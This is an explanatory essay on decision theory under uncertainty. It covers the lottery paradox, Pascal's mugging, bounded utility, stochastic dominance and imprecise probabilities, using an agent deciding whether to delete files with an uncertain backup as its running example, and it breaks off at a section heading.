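In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described what is now called the lottery paradox. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. An agent's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, which is above the threshold for belief, so the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose. It believes the same of every other ticket. If it also believes whatever follows from its beliefs taken together, it believes that no ticket will win, although it is certain that one will. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help,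 because the same problem arises with 100,000 tickets.

Kyburg's solution was to deny that someone who believes each of several claims should also believe that they are all true. The agent can then believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. But this makes beliefs much less useful as premises, because an agent that combines two of them in an argument has to check its credences to see whether it may believe the conclusion.

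Long tasks have the same problem, but no contradiction reveals it. Suppose an agent copies files to a new disk in 100 steps, each with an independent 0.99 chance of success, and then deletes the originals. If it rounds each chance up to 1, it will conclude that the whole copy is sound, but the probability that all 100 steps succeeded is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

| Number of independent steps | All succeed, at 0.99 each | All succeed, at 0.999 each |
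|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

To be 99% sure that the whole copy is correct, the agent would need a chance of about 0.9999 of getting each of the 100 steps right, assuming that the steps fail independently. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99 when the only possible failure is a shared fault that affects every step, and 0 when no two steps can fail together. So an agent that knows only that each step is 99% reliable can't tell how reliable the whole task is.

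### Acting on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, think that rational action requires knowledge and that high credence is no substitute. They imagine someone who holds a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize and is offered one cent for it. She reasons that she will lose, so keeping the ticket will bring her nothing and she should take the cent. Her premise has a probability of 0.9999, but the reasoning is absurd because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley think the reasoning fails because she doesn't know she will lose.

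"Knowledge and Action" (Hawthorne and Stanley, 2008) proposes that an agent should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if it knows that the proposition is true. The paper adds that this knowledge is enough when the best option if the proposition is true differs from the best option if it is false.

An agent can still act under uncertainty, because it can know how likely something is. If three out of five passers-by say that a restaurant is to the left, you can know that it is probably to the left and turn left for that reason. The agent that is 97% confident of a backup may likewise be entitled to reason from "a backup is 97% likely", but not from "there is a backup". Reasoning from the first premise, it concludes that it should hold.

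Hawthorne and Stanley also want to preserve the principle that someone who knows several things can come to know what she deduces from them. They object to a rival account that violates it. Suppose you are 0.9 confident that one law would fine you for an action and 0.9 confident that another law would, but only 0.8 confident that both would. On the rival account, you might be allowed to rely on either claim but not on both together. To avoid this, they give everything an agent knows a probability of 1, so a hundred known steps can be combined without lowering their probability. But a step with a probability of 0.99 given everything the agent knows is not known, so the agent may not round it up to 1 under this rule.

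The rule is hardest to defend when the stakes are high. If what an agent knows has probability 1, the agent should bet on it at any odds. But Hawthorne and Stanley consider a contract that pays a cent if a claim is true and kills ten children if it is false. Hardly anyone would sign it, even if the claim were something we would normally say we know.

One of their replies is that knowledge depends on the stakes. You may know the claim in ordinary circumstances and stop knowing it when the contract appears. They admit that this doesn't help with bets at small stakes but extreme odds, such as risking three dollars to win a million-millionth of a penny. Someone who relied on this reply alone would have to say you should accept such bets on anything you know.

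Their other reply separates the choice from the character of the person making it. Someone who knows the claim may be right to sign, but by signing she shows that she would also sign in similar cases where she only seemed to know. The distinction is reasonable but offers little help to anyone designing an agent. Suppose two agents read identical log lines, but only one has a working backup. If the line was good enough for knowledge, the agent with the backup obeys the rule when it deletes its files, while the other breaks the rule but has an excuse. Neither can tell from the log which agent it is, so both have to follow the same policy. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* suggests that the principle is controversial mainly because it implies that only knowledge could warrant acting on a proposition.

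### Belief as a default

Ross and Schroeder compare two cases in which Sarah has the same evidence but chooses differently. Hannah has made three sandwiches and told Sarah that the almond butter one is on the right. The one in the middle is tuna, and the one on the left is peanut butter and looks just like the almond butter one. In the first case, a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, and Sarah gives her the sandwich on the right. In the second, Sarah's guest is her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, and she gives him the tuna sandwich because the other two look alike.

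On one explanation, belief is credence above a threshold that rises with the stakes, so when Sarah's nephew arrives, she stops believing what Hannah told her. Ross and Schroeder object that this makes beliefs unstable. Someone may be extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but unwilling to bet her life on it to win a penny. On this view, offering her the bet would make her stop believing it. The view also seems to set the threshold too low for propositions that make no difference to any choice the agent faces. Most of us never face a choice that depends on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache was once twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long, so almost any credence would seem to be enough for us to believe that it was.

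On their account, believing something involves being automatically disposed to treat it as true in reasoning, but this disposition is overridden when the harm from being wrong is salient. In both cases, Sarah believes the sandwich on the right is almond butter. When her nephew is there, she stops relying on that belief and reasons with probabilities instead. After he leaves, she can rely on it again without reconsidering the evidence. In later work, Schroeder argues that the account still lets stakes affect which beliefs are rational, but only in a limited and stable way.

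This describes fairly well how an agent could round most of the time and still be careful about files. Wimmer (2021) disputes the claim that anyone who believes something must have such a disposition. An engineer could adopt the policy without settling that question, but would need to decide what should override the default. If the agent doesn't notice that its guest has an allergy, nothing will override it. The 100-step copy is harder, because an error at any one step may seem easy to fix, while the deletion at the end relies on every step. An agent that checks only the stakes of the current step will never see a reason to stop rounding. Ross and Schroeder suggest judging beliefs by the procedures that produce them, and by how well those procedures balance the effort of thinking against the quality of the resulting choices. By that standard, a good procedure for long tasks would have to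 track how much doubt the agent has already ignored.

### Pascal's mugging

So far, the possible loss R has had a limit. Without one, no probability above zero is small enough to ignore in advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with a case called Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you follow Cromwell's rule, you give his promise some probability above zero, say one in a trillion. If the reward is worth 10¹⁵ units of utility, its expected utility is

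10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000

Under the expected utility rule, you should hand over your wallet if it is worth 100 units. If you find the stranger's promise even less believable than that, the stranger can promise more to make up for it.

You could resist the stranger if your credence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew. For example, if a promise a thousand times larger were always at least a thousand times less likely to be true, the stranger would gain nothing by increasing it. Cromwell's rule allows this, but the laws of probability don't guarantee that a reasonable agent's credences will fall this quickly.

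In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) points out that people who want to do as much good as possible face similar choices. They can fund public health programmes that will probably help many people, or work to reduce the risk of human extinction, which has a much smaller chance of a much larger effect. He cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being correct, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing that future is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation, far more than the number of people alive today. Tarsney doesn't think it would be irrational to act on such a small chance, but he finds it hard to believe that we are required to.

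### Ignoring small probabilities

One way to refuse the mugger is to round the probability that he will keep his promise down to zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that we should neglect very small probabilities, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of the idea. In the simplest version, an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below some threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000 and the mugger is less likely than that to keep his promise, the agent ignores it however much he offers.

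Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that if we ignore outcomes below a probability threshold, the result depends on how we group outcomes. Suppose you have an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Counted as one outcome, this is far above the threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If we count each way as a separate outcome, the rule ignores them all and treats the chance of ten more years as worth nothing.

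An agent can also overlook a serious risk by dividing it into negligible ones. Suppose a file has a 0.5% chance of having no backup, split evenly among 1,000 possible faults. Each fault then has a 0.0005% chance, below the threshold of 0.001%, so an agent that considers them one at a time ignores them all. This is the lottery paradox in reverse, since the agent rounds each ticket's chance of winning down to zero and forgets that one of them will win. Repetition can also make a negligible risk serious. An agent that takes a one-in-a-million risk a million times, independently, has about a 63% chance of at least one accident.

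Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in 100,000, it ignores a good outcome if the chance of getting something at least that good is below one in 100,000. This solves the problem of grouping, because dividing ten happy years into many variants doesn't change the chance of getting something about that good or better.

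But ignoring chances below a threshold makes the exact threshold very important. A chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. This approach also doesn't rule out long shots, since an agent with a threshold of 0.00001 will still give up any sure thing for a 0.000011 chance of something good enough. It can also lead an agent to ignore rare disasters. With a threshold of 1%, an agent that is 99.5% confident of a backup would delete the file even if losing it would do a billion units of harm.

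### Bounded utility

Another way to refuse is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose an agent values an amount x of some good at

u(x) = 1,000·x / (x + 1,000)

This utility is close to x for small amounts and never reaches 1,000. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ units of the good is then worth less than a billionth of a unit of utility, while a wallet containing 100 units is worth about 91. The mugger can't raise the value of the offer above that billionth by promising more.

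The drawback is that the limit also affects ordinary choices. This agent prefers a certain 1,000 units (utility 500) to an even chance of 10,000 (expected utility about 455). Setting the limit higher reduces this effect, but some choices will always be close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss in which heads gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails gives you an hour of misery. Someone offers to increase the prize for heads to 10⁸⁰ years if you accept one more second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, you should refuse.

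The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't settle whether utility should be bounded in this way. As Tarsney notes, they allow utility to be any increasing function of the number of lives saved, provided that the agent maximises its expectation. An agent that satisfies them can therefore reject the mugger's reasoning, but it can also prefer a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. Someone who believes that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good needs a separate reason to bound the utility of saving lives.

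Buchak's risk-weighted rule doesn't solve the problem by itself either. If the agent squares the probability, the mugger's offer of 10¹⁵ is worth only 10⁻⁹, but an offer of 10²⁷ is again worth 1,000.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney's alternative starts from a weaker principle. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Almost everyone agrees that we should not choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that avoiding dominated options could be the only requirement.

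A rule against choosing stochastically dominated options can require more than it first seems to. Neither one unit of value for certain nor an even chance of four units dominates the other, because the sure thing gives a better chance of getting at least one unit and the gamble gives a better chance of getting at least four. But Tarsney proves that if an agent cares about the total value of the world and is very uncertain about how much value there is apart from its own choice, an option with higher expected value comes to dominate, given enough uncertainty of the right kind.

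Suppose, for example, that the background value is distributed symmetrically around zero, and the chance that it lies more than d units from zero is e^(−d/s), where s measures the agent's uncertainty. If s is 10, the total has about a 45% chance of being below zero when the agent takes the sure unit and about a 42% chance when it takes the gamble. The gamble also makes the total less likely to fall short of any other given level, so it dominates the sure unit.

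The mugger's offer is much harder to make dominant, because accepting it raises the total with a probability of only 10⁻¹², while keeping the wallet raises it by 100 for certain. With a background of the same shape, handing over the wallet dominates only if s is above about 10¹⁴, a trillion times the value of the wallet. For the even gamble, s = 2 is enough. Tarsney's second main result is that an option is less likely to dominate when its advantage depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. So an agent may be required to take ordinary good gambles but free to refuse the mugger.

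How small a probability an agent may ignore depends on how uncertain the agent is. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* suggests that our uncertainty about the value in the universe is probably extreme enough for some speculative gambles to beat a guaranteed payoff. It is odd that what you should do about a wallet could depend on your uncertainty about distant galaxies, but Tarsney defends this conclusion in part of his paper.

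A more practical objection is that the rule often doesn't settle which option to choose. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, thinks it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates, and would keep stochastic dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. The file example supports the objection. Under the rule, an agent that cares only about its files and has no large background uncertainty may delete or hold at any credence between 0 and 1, because deleting always has some chance of turning out better than holding and some chance of turning out worse.

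### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that any way of evaluating tiny chances of enormous payoffs has a serious drawback. They imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After accepting 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and you die that night.

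Each swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. There are three ways to respond:

- Timidity: at some point, a tiny reduction in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size, so you should refuse a swap.
- Recklessness: for any sure thing and any probability above zero, there is a prize large enough that you should give up the sure thing for that chance of winning it.
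- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

To see why these are the only responses, suppose we start with any sure payoff. If timidity is false, we can always make up for a slightly lower probability of the prize by making the prize larger. Repeating this a finite number of times can bring the probability down to any level above zero. If betterness is transitive, the final gamble is better than the original sure payoff, which is what recklessness claims. The argument doesn't assume expected utility or any particular numbers.

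Tail discounting and bounded utility are both timid. Tarsney's rule is timid too, because once a prize is enormous compared with the background uncertainty, no larger prize can make up for even a slightly lower chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is harder to accept than the devil's story suggests. They compare a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 9.9% chance of saving some vast number. A timid theory may imply that no number is large enough to make the second gamble better. But we can get from the first gamble to the second in small steps. In the first step, whenever the original gamble would have saved 1,000 people, the new one has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 and a 1% chance of saving 999, which is surely an improvement. Each later step multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 steps, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving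 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who denies that this is better than the original gamble has to reject one of the steps or give up transitivity.

Timid theories also give strange weight to distant events. If value has an upper limit, the importance of lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty depends on how much good has already happened in remote galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas show that timid theories in general have similar problems unless we discount what happens far away. Bounded utility can even favor long shots. Suppose a utopia has a well-documented happy past, but its historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations faked the records. If the records are accurate, the world may already be so close to the limit that further benefits hardly count. It could then be better to help a few people on the tiny chance that the records are false than to help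 everyone if they are true.

### Accepting the long shot

Because of these drawbacks, some philosophers prefer recklessness. Hayden Wilkinson (2022) defends nearly the same view under the name "fanaticism". Its supporters can point out that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. In real life, an offer like the mugger's would also make us suspect a trick or doubt our own judgement, and these suspicions may affect our reaction even when the example rules them out.

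But recklessness conflicts with principles that are at least as plausible as our intuition about the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a gamble. If recklessness is true, then given a payoff x₀, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. The gamble offers a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃, and so on without end. It is at least as good as the 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁ for certain. By the same reasoning, it is better than every other payoff it could produce.

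Whatever you win from the gamble, you would rather have the gamble back. If one option must be better than another whenever it is better than every possible result of the other, then the gamble is better than itself. The construction generalises the St Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on, and has infinite expected utility.

A reckless agent is also likely to become obsessed with infinite payoffs. If it would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of some larger finite good, it should do the same for an equal chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, and continue as the evidence against it grows. Under Cromwell's rule, no amount of evidence would bring their credence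 to zero.

An agent may not be able to avoid recklessness by adopting a timid theory, because it can also be uncertain about which theory of value is correct. Suppose the agent and all the theories it takes seriously rank simple gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two gambles when every theory ranks them equally, and prefers one when at least one theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero. If even one of those functions is unbounded, the sum will normally be unbounded too, and the agent will be reckless. This holds whether the agent's credence in the reckless theory is 50% or one in a billion.

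Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's "My Favourite Theory" avoids this result by having the agent follow only the theory in which it has the most credence. But this is rounding again, because it amounts to treating every other theory as false. Which theory the agent follows also depends on how we group them. An agent with 10% credence in each of six versions of a timid theory and 40% in a single reckless theory would follow the reckless one, even though it has 60% credence that some version of the timid theory is right.

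## How should an agent choose when it has no single probability?

Every rule so far requires the agent to have one credence in each possibility, such as 0.97 that a backup exists. The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes choices that many people seem to make without such a number. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You will draw one ball at random. You choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

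| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Let r, b and y be someone's credences in the three colours. Preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No credences meet both conditions. Changing the utilities can't explain the preferences, because every bet has the same two prizes. Buchak's risk-weighted rule can't explain them either, because with two prizes it always favours the higher chance of winning. People are choosing the bets whose chances they know. Bet I has a chance of exactly 1/3 of winning and bet IV exactly 2/3, while the chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for bet II and from 1/3 to 1 for bet III.

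Ellsberg relied on informal questioning, not a controlled experiment. He reports that a number of people, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking about the conflict with Savage's axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the pattern robust among many experimental subjects, though some later experiments suggest it is less common than people thought. It also reports Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's rival explanation, that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of having an advantage. If you think the experimenter will put in few black balls when you bet on black, and few yellow ones when you bet on yellow, you can make the popular choices with precise credences. So the choices alone don't show that people lack precise credences, or that they should lack them.

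### Why thin evidence might call for a set

For someone who knows nothing more about the sixty balls, Ellsberg writes the remaining possibilities as the set of distributions (1/3, x, 2/3 − x) over red, black and yellow, with x anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Some philosophers think a set like this can be an agent's whole state of belief. The agent then has an imprecise credence, meaning that a set of probability functions represents its beliefs because the evidence does not single out one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. In the urn example, the members disagree about black and about yellow, but all give "black or yellow" a probability of 2/3. When the agent learns something, each member conditionalizes on it.

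James Joyce wants sets of probabilities because evidence has weight as well as balance. Suppose you have tossed one coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads, and you know nothing about another coin. A precise agent will probably have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both, although it has good evidence about only one. Joyce would keep 0.5 for the familiar coin and use a set running from 0 to 1 for the other. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes two others with similar views before arguing against them. Isaac Levi held that an exact figure can be unwarranted and arbitrary on the available evidence, and Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. They are describing limits of the evidence, not of our ability to calculate. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of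 toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see how any amount of computing power would tell you how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste.

A precise agent can also register the difference between the coins in how much its credence changes with new evidence. If it starts by treating every bias of the unfamiliar coin as equally probable, a single head raises its credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. If it started the same way with the familiar coin and saw fifty heads in a hundred tosses, one more head would raise its credence only to about 0.505. The Encyclopedia replies that this difference doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin. That is true, but a defender of expected utility can answer that an agent making a single bet has no reason to prefer the familiar coin.

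Sets of probabilities also arise when an agent knows how probable two things are but not how they are related. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.98 that the nightly job copied some files and 0.015 that a colleague copied them by hand. If the colleague copies files only when the job has failed, the agent's credence that a backup exists should be 0.98 + 0.015 = 0.995. If the colleague copies only files that the job has also copied, it should be 0.98. An agent with no evidence about the colleague's habits could therefore have a credence that ranges from 0.98 to 0.995. This is different from having one credence in that range and not knowing what it is.

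### Four rules for a set

The threshold for deleting the files is 0.99, so the members of this set disagree about what to do. Deleting has an expected utility of −1.0 at a credence of 0.98 and +0.5 at 0.995, while holding is worth 0 on every member. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give exact definitions of the first three of these rules:

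- Worst-case expectation, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis: find each act's lowest expected utility on any member of the set, and choose an act for which this is highest.
- E-admissibility, proposed by Levi: an act is permissible if there is at least one member of the set on which no available act has a higher expected utility.
- Maximality, Walley's rule: an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected utility on every member of the set.
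- The Hurwicz rule, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz: fix a weight α between 0 and 1, give each act a score of α times its highest expected utility plus (1 − α) times its lowest, and choose an act with the highest score.

| Rule | Deleting compared with holding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | −1.0 against 0 | Hold |
| E-admissibility | Better at 0.995, worse at 0.98 | Either |
| Maximality | Neither act is better on every member | Either |
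| Hurwicz | 0.5α − (1 − α) = 1.5α − 1, against 0 | Delete only if α is at least 2/3 |

If the agent weights the best and worst cases equally, deleting scores −0.25, so the agent holds off. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, also discusses a rule that considers only the best case. An agent using that rule would delete.

Under the worst-case rule, an agent makes the popular choices from Ellsberg's urn. It chooses bet I over bet II because the worst chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I and 0 for bet II, and it chooses bet IV over bet III because the worst chances are 2/3 and 1/3. The Hurwicz rule gives the same choices if α is below one half. Ellsberg observed that the Hurwicz criterion, as people usually stated it, weights the best and worst payoffs themselves and so ties the bets in each pair, because every bet can pay $100 or nothing. Levi's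 and Walley's rules permit the popular choices but don't require them.

Levi's rule and Walley's rule always permit the same acts when there are only two, but Schervish and colleagues give an example with three acts where the rules differ. Act f pays 1 unit if some event occurs, g pays 1 unit if it doesn't, and h pays 0.4 either way. The agent's credence in the event runs from 0.25 to 0.75. An agent that judges acts by their lowest expected utility chooses h, since f and g are each worth only 0.25 at worst. Walley's rule permits all three acts, because no act is better than another under every probability in that range. Levi's rule excludes h, because either f or g is worth at least 0.5 under each probability. If the agent can also toss a fair coin to decide between f and g, that option has an expected utility of 0.5 whether or not the event occurs, so Walley's rule then excludes h as well.

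Each rule has a drawback for the agent's designer. The worst-case rule's verdict depends only on the lowest probability in the set, so the agent would still hold off on deleting if the set ran from 0.98 to 0.9999. The permissive rules allow either choice here, so something else has to settle the decision. If the agent simply deletes whenever it is permitted to, it will act here as if its credence were 0.995.

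Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, doesn't think a theory should try to settle more. He imagines a farmer who has to choose a crop without knowing its costs, yield or price. The farmer wants to choose reasonably from the crops available, and doesn't need advice on keeping that choice consistent with choices among options he will never have. Manski concludes that any rule is rational if it respects weak and stochastic dominance, and that maximising expected utility has no special status. This is even more permissive than Walley's rule, since it would allow deletion even if deleting had negative expected utility under every probability in the set.

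### Elga's pair of bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent must have precise credences, because no acceptable rule tells an agent with imprecise ones how to choose. He considers two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. On bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 otherwise. On bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 otherwise. You know that someone will offer you A and then B, and that you will learn nothing about H in between. You care only about money and value every dollar equally. Accepting both bets guarantees you $5, so Elga thinks it is irrational to refuse both, whatever you believe about H.

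Bet A wins 15 if a claim is false and loses 10 if it is true, and bet B does the reverse. An agent with a precise credence p in the claim never refuses both bets. A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4, so at least one bet is favorable at every p. But if the agent's credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A runs from +12.5 down to −5, and that of B from −7.5 up to +10. If the agent considers each bet separately as it is offered, Levi's and Walley's rules permit it to refuse A and then B.

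The agent with the files could make the same mistake. Suppose that after deciding whether to delete them, it is offered a contract that costs 0.75 units and pays 100 if the files turn out to have no backup. Deleting the files and buying the contract gives a net gain of 0.25 whether or not a backup exists. On its own, the contract has an expected utility between −0.25 and +1.25, so the agent may leave the files alone, decline the contract and gain nothing.

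Elga considers several ways to prevent this. An agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint of its range, in this case 0.45. It would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, which should seem odd to anyone who thinks the evidence is too thin to determine an exact credence. Alternatively, the set could narrow whenever the agent acts, so that refusing A leaves only credences of at least 0.6. But then putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain, although your clothes are no evidence about the weather. Or the agent could refuse A while planning to accept B. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she refuses B, the consequences for her are the same whether she has just refused A or was never offered it. He concludes that refusing B can't be rational in one case and irrational in the other.

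Elga later withdrew part of the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that an agent which follows the worst-case rule and looks ahead will take both bets. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because that replaces a possible loss with a sure $5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, because B has a negative expected value under some of the probabilities in the set. When offered A, the agent is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so it accepts. Others, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objected that Elga had not shown that imprecise agents must violate his principle.

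This doesn't rescue the permissive rules, which allow the agent to refuse B after refusing A. Levi accepted that consequence. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga assumes too much about what makes a sequence of choices rational. The disagreement over Sally resembles the one over separability in money-pump arguments. Under Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it previously turned down, an agent that has refused A must accept B, because refusing both is worse than the sure $5 it could have had by accepting both. Elga would say that Sally's past refusal gives her no reason to accept B. But she has no preference about B on its own, so the policy never requires her to act against a preference, and following it protects her from a foreseeable loss.

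Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, thinks we can avoid the conclusion by treating an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. Every exact credence between 0.1 and 0.8 makes it wrong to refuse both bets, so someone who holds this view could say that refusing both is definitely wrong, even though it is indefinite which refusal is the mistake. The Encyclopedia replies more generally that trouble with sequences of choices wouldn't show that sets of probabilities misrepresent belief. Agents that can't compare two goods have similar trouble, and few people conclude from this that all goods are comparable.

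The dispute matters most when the sets are wide. If every available act might have very good or very bad expected consequences, the permissive rules may allow all of them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *subjective probabilities should be sharp* agrees with Elga and therefore dismisses an argument that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to any other.

### When evidence widens the set

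An agent that follows the worst-case rule can handle Elga's bets, but it may pay money to avoid relevant information, as Elga notes in his errata. One reason is dilation, in which new evidence widens the agent's range of credences.

Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a proposition X about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't see which side is heads, and tosses it. Your credence in heads is 1/2. The coin then lands with "X" showing. It landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so for each member of your set

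p(heads | "X" shows) = ½·p(X) / (½·p(X) + ½·(1 − p(X))) = p(X)

Since your credence in X runs from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now does too. If you had seen "not X", each member's credence in heads would have become 1 − p(X), which also runs from 0 to 1. Whichever side you see, your credence in heads goes from a precise value to the widest possible range.

White objects that you knew this would happen. Under the reflection principle, your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later, so you should already have had the full range. Defenders of sets reply that every probability function in the set obeys the principle. A function with a credence of 0.9 in X moves to 0.9 in heads if "X" shows and to 0.1 if "not X" shows, which average to its original 0.5. The ranges after "X" and "not X" look the same, but they consist of different probability functions. This answers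 the charge of inconsistency well, but the agent still has to choose with the wider set.

Suppose the agent has a precise credence of 0.995 that some files have a backup, and an unread log contains a 0 or a 1 that correctly reports whether they do. The agent doesn't know which digit means there is a backup, and its credence that it's 1 runs from 0.1 to 0.9. By Bayes' rule, reading either digit would give it a range of credences in a backup from about 0.957 to 0.9994. The expected utility of deleting the files would then run from about −3.3 to +0.9, so under the worst-case rule the agent would not delete them and would get 0. If it doesn't read the log, it can delete the files with an expected utility of +0.5. It would therefore give up almost half a unit of expected utility to leave the log unread. An agent with precise credences would not, because I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information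 doesn't lower the expected utility of such an agent's choices.

Evidence can also fail to narrow a set of probabilities. If an agent's credence in a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1, it will still have that range after any evidence short of proof. Cromwell's rule excludes 0 and 1 themselves, but this doesn't help, because the set still includes values so close to 0 that they stay low however strong the evidence is. Walley recommends starting with a nearly uninformative set. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true raises it to between about 0.991 and 0.9999. But the agent then needs a reason to start at 0.1 rather than 0.001, and the thin evidence that led it to use a set may not provide one.

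### One probability for betting

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley (2015) compares two strategies for agents that lack precise opinions. They can adopt a new decision rule, or they can make up their minds. Philippe Smets developed a procedure for the second strategy, in which an agent keeps a richer state of belief and turns it into a single probability function only when it has to choose. He called the resulting probabilities pignistic, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet.

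In Smets's theory, the agent distributes a total weight of 1 over groups of possibilities as well as single ones. For Ellsberg's urn, it puts 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "black or yellow" as a group. When it has to bet, it divides each group's weight equally among its members, so each colour gets a probability of 1/3. For the files, it could put 0.98 on "backup", 0.005 on "no backup", and 0.015 on the two as a group. Its betting probability for a backup is then 0.98 + 0.0075 = 0.9875. Deleting has an expected utility of −0.25, so the agent holds off.

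This agent will accept at least one of Elga's bets because it bets with ordinary probabilities. It will also be indifferent between bets I and II, and between III and IV, so Smets's proposal does not support the popular choices. Elga's complaint about the midpoint also applies to the proposal, since 0.9875 is the midpoint of the original range.

The richer state does affect how the agent learns. Suppose someone looks at the ball from the urn and says it isn't yellow. A precise agent that began with 1/3 for each colour now gives red and black 1/2 each. Smets's agent transfers the weight on "black or yellow" to black, so it gives red 1/3 and black 2/3. An agent with the full set of distributions would have credences in red ranging from 1/3 to 1.

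The transfer exposes the agent to a loss if it always trades at its betting probabilities. Before anyone looks at the ball, the agent will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is red and refunds the price if the ball is yellow. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it will sell the ticket for 34 cents. The agent therefore loses 16 cents if the ball is red or black and breaks even if the ball is yellow. The precise agent would still value the ticket at 50 cents and would refuse to sell it for 34.

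## When should an uncertain agent check, ask or abstain?

So far the agent could only delete the files or leave them alone. A real agent could usually look for the backup first, or ask the files' owner. Checking and asking have drawbacks too, so the agent has to compare their expected utility with that of its other options.

### Good's theorem

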